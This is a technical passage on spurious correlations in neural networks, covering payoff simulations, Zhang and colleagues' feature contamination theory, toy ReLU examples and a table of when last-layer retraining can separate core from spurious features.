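Li and colleagues' simulation starts with $w_1$ = 0.02 and $w_2$ = 0.4. With these values and g = 0.5, if 10% of all the examples train the core neurons, those examples get a payoff of −0.41 under full-batch descent, and the others get 0.56. In batches of one, the payoffs are 1.18 and 0.59. A core-training example that is alone in its batch is not influenced by the larger group. It also has more loss left to remove, because the spurious neurons have already had much of their training.

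Li and colleagues assume separate neurons, so their theorems can't support that assumption. They checked it on a network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, where penalized refits selected three neurons for the digit and a different one for the colour. A neuron chosen at random would differ from those three 91% of the time, so the check adds little evidence.

### Neurons that mix in irrelevant features

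The work of Zhang and colleagues on feature contamination is a more basic challenge to the premise, because it describes how a nonlinear network can put both kinds of feature into the same neurons. Their inputs are sums of perpendicular feature directions $m_j$ with random strengths $z_j$ between 0 and 1:

$$x=\sum_{j\in\text{core}}y\,z_j m_j+\sum_{j\in\text{background}}z_j m_j .$$

Only the core part depends on the label, and in the test domain the background strengths lie between −1 and 0.

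Consider a neuron with a positive output weight that fires on a share $q_+$ of the positive examples and $q_-$ of the negative ones. Positive examples push its weights towards x and negative examples push them away from x. The core features change sign with the label, so both classes strengthen them. The background features do not change sign, so the two classes pull them in opposite directions. If the firing does not depend on any one feature, the growth rates of a core and a background weight are in the ratio

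$$(q_++q_-)\;:\;(q_+-q_-).$$

At first the neuron fires equally often for both classes, and the background weight doesn't grow. Once the neuron fires on 95% of positive and 5% of negative examples, the background weight grows 0.9 times as fast as the core weight. In a linear network every neuron is always active, so the background weight doesn't grow.

In networks with many features, Zhang and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons come to fire on nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. In a constant fraction of the neurons, the combined background weight reaches the same order as the combined core weight, up to logarithmic factors.

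These theorems keep the last layer fixed, so they don't show whether refitting it could repair the damage. A small example suggests that this depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the neuron for class +1 outputs ReLU(y + 1.2b), where b is the background level, and the neuron for class −1 outputs ReLU(−y + 1.2b). At a training level of b = 0.5, the neuron matching the label outputs 1.6 and the other outputs 0.

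At a test level of b = −0.5, the matching neuron outputs 0.4. The network still predicts the correct class, and refitting the last layer can restore the score by multiplying its weights by four. At b = −0.9, both neurons output 0 for both classes, so no last layer can recover the label. Zhang and colleagues' theorem that the network fails in the test domain covers both cases because it bounds the hinge loss, which penalizes correct predictions with small margins as well as wrong ones.

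Balanced retraining data would not prevent this failure, because balancing removes the correlation between background and label, and here the two were already uncorrelated. Refitting the last layer would require examples from the test domain, and even those would not help once the neurons are inactive.

The experiments show parts of this mechanism in deep networks. Image networks trained to copy CLIP's representations had neurons that responded much more selectively to particular classes than neurons in untrained networks did, but they were less selective on images from shifted domains. When Zhang and colleagues padded CIFAR-10 images with red pixels unrelated to the label, visualizations of a ResNet's learned features showed clear colour differences. In simulations, the contamination also appeared with other activation functions and adaptive optimizers. These results don't measure how much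 of the error on real shifted data comes from contamination.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on sufficiently diverse data keeps the irrelevant features but arranges them linearly in the representation, as last-layer retraining requires. If they are right, this would help explain why retraining works so well on Waterbirds, where the networks start from ImageNet weights.

### When a refit can succeed

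Completely separate neurons are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the representation has two entries, each of the form $a_i c+b_i s+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, where c and s are the core and spurious features with values ±1 and the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and standard normal. Weights proportional to $b_2$ and $-b_1$ cancel the spurious feature. The accuracy in every group is then

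$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|a_1b_2-a_2b_1|}{\sigma\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}}\right).$$

In the cases below, this is the highest worst-group accuracy that any last layer can reach.

| Core and spurious weights of the two entries | Noise σ = 0.1 | Noise σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6) | 99.7% | 82% |
| (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.7) | 83% | 62% |
| (0.25, 0.75) twice | 50% | 50% |

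Retraining therefore works only if the directions have clearly different mixtures of core and spurious features, and the core signal remains large relative to the noise after the spurious part cancels. Mixed neurons are harmless if their mixtures differ enough and the noise is small. If all the neurons share one mixture, retraining cannot separate the features, however much data it uses.

The retraining data must also be balanced, or the refit will not produce the cancelling weights even where they exist. In the two-margin model, retraining on data with p = 0.9 leaves a spurious margin of at least 1.10 no matter how strong the core feature is. The mixtures must also stay the same between the retraining data and the test domain, and feature contamination can break this condition.
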